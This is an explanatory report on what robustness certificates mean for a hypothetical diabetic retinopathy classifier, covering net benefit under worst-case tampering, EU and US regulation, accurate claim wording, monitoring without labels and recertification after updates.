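MASAI and the Nairobi trial didn't compare different descriptions of the same software, so they can't show whether a word such as "certified" or "guaranteed" makes clinicians check less carefully. It might, because "certified" sounds like "correct", but a wrong output can be certified too. Researchers could test this by showing clinicians the same images and outputs with and without the word. Some of the certified outputs would have to be wrong, and the main measure would be how often clinicians accept the wrong ones.

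Suppose graders briefly check every "no disease" result from the hypothetical retinal classifier and catch half of its 400 missed cases, leaving 200. If the word "certified" on all 400 results led graders to catch only a quarter, 300 people with referable disease would go home without a referral, 100 more than before, even though the certificates were mathematically correct.

### Net benefit

A hospital comparing classifiers has to weigh detected cases against false alarms. Net benefit does this with a single number. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* defines it as

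$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t},$$

where $TP$ is the number of true positives, $FP$ the number of false positives and $N$ the number of people tested. The value $t$ is the probability of disease at which a clinician would just decide to act. As *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains, it also expresses how much worse the clinician considers an untreated case than an unnecessary treatment. At 10% the factor is nine, so each false alarm cancels one-ninth of a detected case.

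For the hospital's 100,000 hypothetical patients, the classifier gives 4,600 true positives and 7,600 false ones. At $t$ = 10%, the net benefit is

$$0.046 - 0.076 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 0.038.$$

This is equivalent to detecting about 3,800 cases with no false positives. If an attacker altered every photograph by an amount within the radius, the certified worst case would be at least 4,300 true positives and at most 17,100 false positives, which gives 0.043 − 0.171/9, or 0.024.

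In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) advise looking at a range of values of $t$, because clinicians and patients weigh the harms differently. A test should also have a higher net benefit than referring everyone or referring no one, which has a net benefit of zero.

| $t$, hypothetical retinal classifier | Unaltered photographs | Certified floor | Refer everyone |
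|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.038 | 0.024 | −0.056 |
| 20% | 0.027 | 0.000 | −0.188 |
| 30% | 0.013 | −0.030 | −0.357 |

The classifier is better than referring no one as long as $t$ is below its positive predictive value, which is 37.7% on unaltered photographs and 20.1% at the floor. At $t$ = 30%, the certificates therefore don't rule out an attack within the radius that makes the classifier worse than no screening.

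The floor applies in this calculation only if the certified sensitivity and specificity hold for the hospital's own patients, measured against correct labels. Every alteration must also stay within the radius and leave the true diagnosis unchanged. If nobody alters the photographs, the net benefit is 0.038 with or without certificates.

The value of the certificates thus depends on how often tampering occurs. Suppose a rival vendor offers a classifier with no certificates but a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. Its net benefit on unaltered photographs at $t$ = 10% is 0.042, compared with 0.038 for the certified classifier. But an attack might make all the rival's answers wrong, as happened to Finlayson and colleagues' network, giving it a net benefit of −0.106. If attackers picked photographs at random, the certified classifier would be the better choice once they altered more than about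 3.5% of them. An insurer trying to avoid paying for treatment would alter only photographs of diseased eyes, and then about 520 altered photographs, or 0.5% of the total, would be enough to make the certified classifier the better choice.

Both figures assume that attacks on the rival are as effective as possible and that no attack exceeds the certified radius. If attacks on the rival were less effective, or some attacks on the certified classifier exceeded that radius, tampering would have to be more common before the certificates made up for the loss of accuracy.

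Net benefit also includes every detected case, whether or not the patient receives care. At the referral and attendance rates given earlier, only 63% of the people flagged would see a specialist. If those who never attend count as neither a benefit nor a harm, the net benefit on unaltered photographs falls from 0.038 to 0.024. For this hypothetical hospital, losing patients between the result and the appointment would reduce net benefit as much as a worst-case attack, within the radius, on every photograph.

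## What to require before and after a classifier is put to use

The main EU and US rules for medical AI require evidence of accuracy but not a robustness certificate, and a certificate can't replace that evidence. It can still help a vendor show that its product resists tampering. If the hospital in the hypothetical retinal example wants more than the legal minimum, it has to write its own requirements into the purchase contract, starting with the wording of the vendor's claim.

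### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the AI Act's rule that high-risk systems must reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The instructions for use must declare the level of accuracy and how the vendor measured it. The article sets no minimum sensitivity and no robustness radius.

The article also uses "robustness" differently from most computer scientists, to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which a vendor may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. It puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity, along with poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality. A certificate for small pixel changes therefore helps with only one part of the cybersecurity requirement. It helps with robustness in the article's sense only if the perturbation set includes faults that occur in clinics, such as poor exposure.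 The certificate is irrelevant to the declared accuracy, which for a diagnostic classifier should be its sensitivity and specificity on unaltered images.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* suggests that vendors document the system's error rates and limits, and test it under difficult or imperfect conditions. That documentation could include a robustness certificate alongside the results of tests on blurred and badly exposed photographs.

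Most AI medical devices count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them before sale, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 15 applies to them from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Products already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital that buys the hypothetical classifier in December 2026 might therefore use it for years without these rules applying.

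Vendors also lack an agreed test. A product that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially published for this purpose, counts as complying with the matching part of the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one such standard had appeared, and it concerns quality management.

The rules could change again before 2028. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would amend the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk requirements would then apply to medical devices only if a further EU act imposed them. Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara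 votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament was due to vote in December.

### US guidance and international standards

The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers report measures such as sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, both overall and for subgroups of patients. A certificate doesn't help with this reporting, but it would be useful evidence on model evasion, which the draft lists as a security threat to consider and in which somebody alters an input to cause a wrong result. The recommendations aren't binding, and a vendor should check for a later version before applying.

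A hospital can't tell from authorization alone how much clinical evidence exists for a device. Coleman (2026), in *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, cites a study of 903 AI devices that the agency had authorized. About half came with reports of clinical performance studies, and the documents for a quarter stated that no such studies had been done. In another study, 60 of 950 devices had recalls, and devices without clinical validation had more recalls each. That doesn't prove that validation prevents recalls, because companies that skip it may be less careful in other ways too. Of the 182 recall events, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, which a certificate of stability wouldn't have ruled out.

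ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, is the only one of these texts written for proofs about neural networks. It describes how to choose and apply formal methods, and is intended for results such as strict robustness proofs. A smoothing certificate may not qualify, because it has an error probability. The standard sets no pass mark, so a vendor could follow it correctly and still certify very few images. It also uses "sensitivity" to mean how strongly a network's output reacts to changes in its input. Low sensitivity in this sense is desirable, whereas low diagnostic sensitivity means missed disease, so a vendor that quotes the standard to a hospital should define the word.

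STARD-AI (2025) extends the STARD 2015 reporting guideline to studies of AI, adding items on datasets, the system under test, and bias and fairness. It covers what researchers report about diagnostic accuracy, so a certificate is irrelevant to nearly all of it. Researchers could report certified sensitivity as an additional result, but only alongside the ordinary table of right and wrong answers. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, propose a broader evaluation that includes robustness, by which they mean how performance changes under small, plausible alterations. They also want tests at other sites, because models that do well in internal tests can fail there.

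### Rewriting "provably robust"

Suppose the hypothetical vendor used randomized smoothing and measured all its figures on the smoothed classifier. An accurate version of its claim would be:

> Version 2.1 of the classifier adds random noise (σ = 0.25) to 10,000 copies of each photograph. It reports referable diabetic retinopathy if more than half of the copies score above 0.5. The vendor tested it on 1,000 colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Expert graders had judged that 500 showed referable disease and 500 did not. On the unaltered photographs, the classifier was right for 460 in each group (92%). For 430 diseased eyes (86%) and 410 healthy eyes (82%), the answer was both right and certified. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a certificate means that no change to them with an L2 size below 0.5 would alter the answer, apart from chance variation in the noise. For each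 photograph, the probability of issuing a false certificate is at most 0.001. The certificates do not cover most differences in exposure, focus or camera position, and a certified answer can be wrong.

The first two sentences identify the certified classifier, including its noise and threshold.

Few clinicians will know what an L2 size of 0.5 means, so the vendor should add a comparison. A change of that size, spread evenly over the photograph, alters each pixel value by about a third of one grey level.

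The qualification "apart from chance variation" is needed because the certificate concerns the vote over all possible noise, whereas the software estimates that vote from 10,000 noisy copies. If an alteration brings the true vote close to a tie, the copies could favour the wrong class by chance. The software can guard against this by returning no result when the vote is close.

With an error probability of 0.001 per photograph, the vendor should allow for about one false certificate among the 1,000 photographs. If it instead set the limit at one in a million per photograph, the chance of any false certificate in the whole test would be at most 0.001. The share of noisy copies that must agree for a radius of 0.5 would rise only from about 98.2% to 98.4%. For a strict proof, the vendor would report the verifier's name and version and the kind of arithmetic it assumes, instead of an error probability.

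The hospital should also insist on seeing how many of the 80 wrong answers have certificates, counted separately for missed disease and false alarms.

The message next to an individual patient's result has to be short. "Certified: no disease" would be misleading. A better version is "No referable disease detected. Very small pixel changes would not alter this result, but it may still be wrong." The hospital could test this wording on its staff before using it.

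### Monitoring without labels

Once the classifier is in use, the hospital can record such figures as the share of people flagged, the share of photographs too poor to grade, and the average brightness and sharpness of the photographs. It can do this every day without knowing anyone's true diagnosis.

Suppose the hospital screens 100,000 people a year at 5% prevalence. The hypothetical classifier should flag 12.2% of them. If its specificity fell from 92% to 88%, it would flag 16.0%, and the hospital would probably notice within about 500 patients. But if its sensitivity fell from 92% to 82%, the share flagged would drop only to 11.7%, which is within the range of about 11.5% to 12.9% that chance alone can produce in a month. A fall in prevalence from 5% to 4.4% would lower the share by the same amount, so even a clear drop wouldn't show that the classifier was missing more disease.

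The share of certified results is another useful signal. By the vendor's figures, between 82% and 90% of the hospital's photographs should get certificates, depending on how many wrong answers are certified. If the share drops after the technicians service a camera, they should check that camera. A steady share does not show that the classifier is still accurate, because its scores may be very stable even when it misses a new sign of disease.

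Coleman proposes that, before the classifier runs, software compare the patient's photograph with the developer's training and test images and warn the physician if it is very different. The physician could then skip the classifier, get a second opinion or place less trust in its answer. This check could catch a strange tint or haze that has no effect on certificates. It would probably not catch early disease, since a retina with one faint lesion looks much like the healthy ones in the training data. The system would be voluntary and doesn't exist yet, and the hospital would need the developer's cooperation to build it.

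### How long a fall in sensitivity takes to show

Specialists examine many of the flagged patients anyway, so the hospital soon learns what share of them have the disease. That share reflects a rise in false alarms much more clearly than a rise in missed cases. It would fall from 37.7% to 28.8% if specificity dropped to 88%, but only to 35.0% if sensitivity dropped to 82%.

To find missed cases, specialists have to examine a random sample of the people the classifier cleared. At 92% sensitivity, 4.6 in every 1,000 people cleared have the disease. The table shows how many examinations the hypothetical hospital would need for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity, with at most a 5% chance of a false warning. The last two columns assume 2,000 examinations a year.

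| Sensitivity falls from 92% to | Missed cases per 1,000 cleared | Examinations needed | Time needed | Additional missed cases by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 7.4 | 4,530 | 27 months | 570 |
| 82% | 10.2 | 1,340 | 8 months | 340 |
| 75% | 14.1 | 560 | 3 months | 240 |

The smallest fall does the most harm before anyone detects it, because it takes the longest to detect. A clinic that screens 5,000 people a year would clear about 4,390 of them, so it couldn't reliably detect a fall to 87% within a year even if specialists examined everyone it cleared. Small clinics that use the same software and cameras would have to pool their results.

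These times are optimistic because they assume that prevalence and specificity stay the same, that the hospital knows its starting rate of missed cases exactly, and that it tests for a fall only once. If it checks the results every month, it needs a stricter limit to avoid frequent false alarms, which makes detection slower. Waiting for the next screening visit instead of examining people now would add a year or more.

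The hospital can find missed cases faster by examining more people whose scores were just below the threshold, where such cases are probably more common. It then has to weight each person's result to correct for the uneven sampling. It should still examine some people with very low scores, since otherwise it wouldn't find the classifier's confident mistakes.

### Updates that require a new certificate

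If the vendor changes any step of the calculation that turns pixels into a category, the old certificates may no longer hold. If the calculation stays the same but the photographs or patients change, the certificates still hold for the old photographs, but the published 86% and 82% may be wrong for the new ones.

| Change | Do the old certificates still hold? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | No | Certify again and measure accuracy on photographs not used in training |
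| Weights stored with fewer digits | Only if the proof allowed for it | Certify again and compare accuracy |
| Different noise level in smoothing | No | Certify again and measure accuracy |
| New operating threshold | Only some of them | Recheck certificates and accuracy |
| New cropping or resizing before the network | Only for images processed the old way | Process the test photographs again, then certify them and measure accuracy |
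| New computer or software library | Not necessarily | Rerun the test photographs and check the limits on rounding |
| New camera, or new settings on the old one | Yes, for the old photographs | Measure accuracy and certified shares on new photographs |
| New group of patients | Yes, for the old photographs | Measure accuracy and certified shares on those patients |

The hospital can catch unannounced software changes by saving the scores for a few hundred photographs and scoring the same photographs again every week. With smoothing, each run needs the same random noise, or the scores will vary even if the software hasn't changed. A changed score shows that something in the calculation is different, while identical scores are good evidence, though not proof, that the calculation is the same.

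Checking the classifier with a new camera takes more work, because people with referable disease are much harder to find than healthy volunteers. At 5% prevalence, 300 ordinary patients would include only about 15 with referable disease. The hospital could instead invite 100 people with confirmed disease, with grades in the same proportions as among its own patients. If the classifier detected 92 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity with the new camera would run from about 85% to 96%. The same photographs would also give a local figure for certified sensitivity.

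Whether an update needs a new certificate is separate from whether it needs a regulator's approval. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan describing future updates and how it will test them, then make those updates without a new application each time. The vendor of the retinal classifier could include recertification in its plan and set the lowest acceptable certified sensitivity and specificity before retraining. In the EU, a significant design change after 2 August 2028 would bring an older product under the AI Act's high-risk rules, so a vendor may have a reason to describe a large update as a small one. The hospital's contract should therefore require the vendor to report every change to the network, threshold or image processing, with the new test results, before the update reaches patients.
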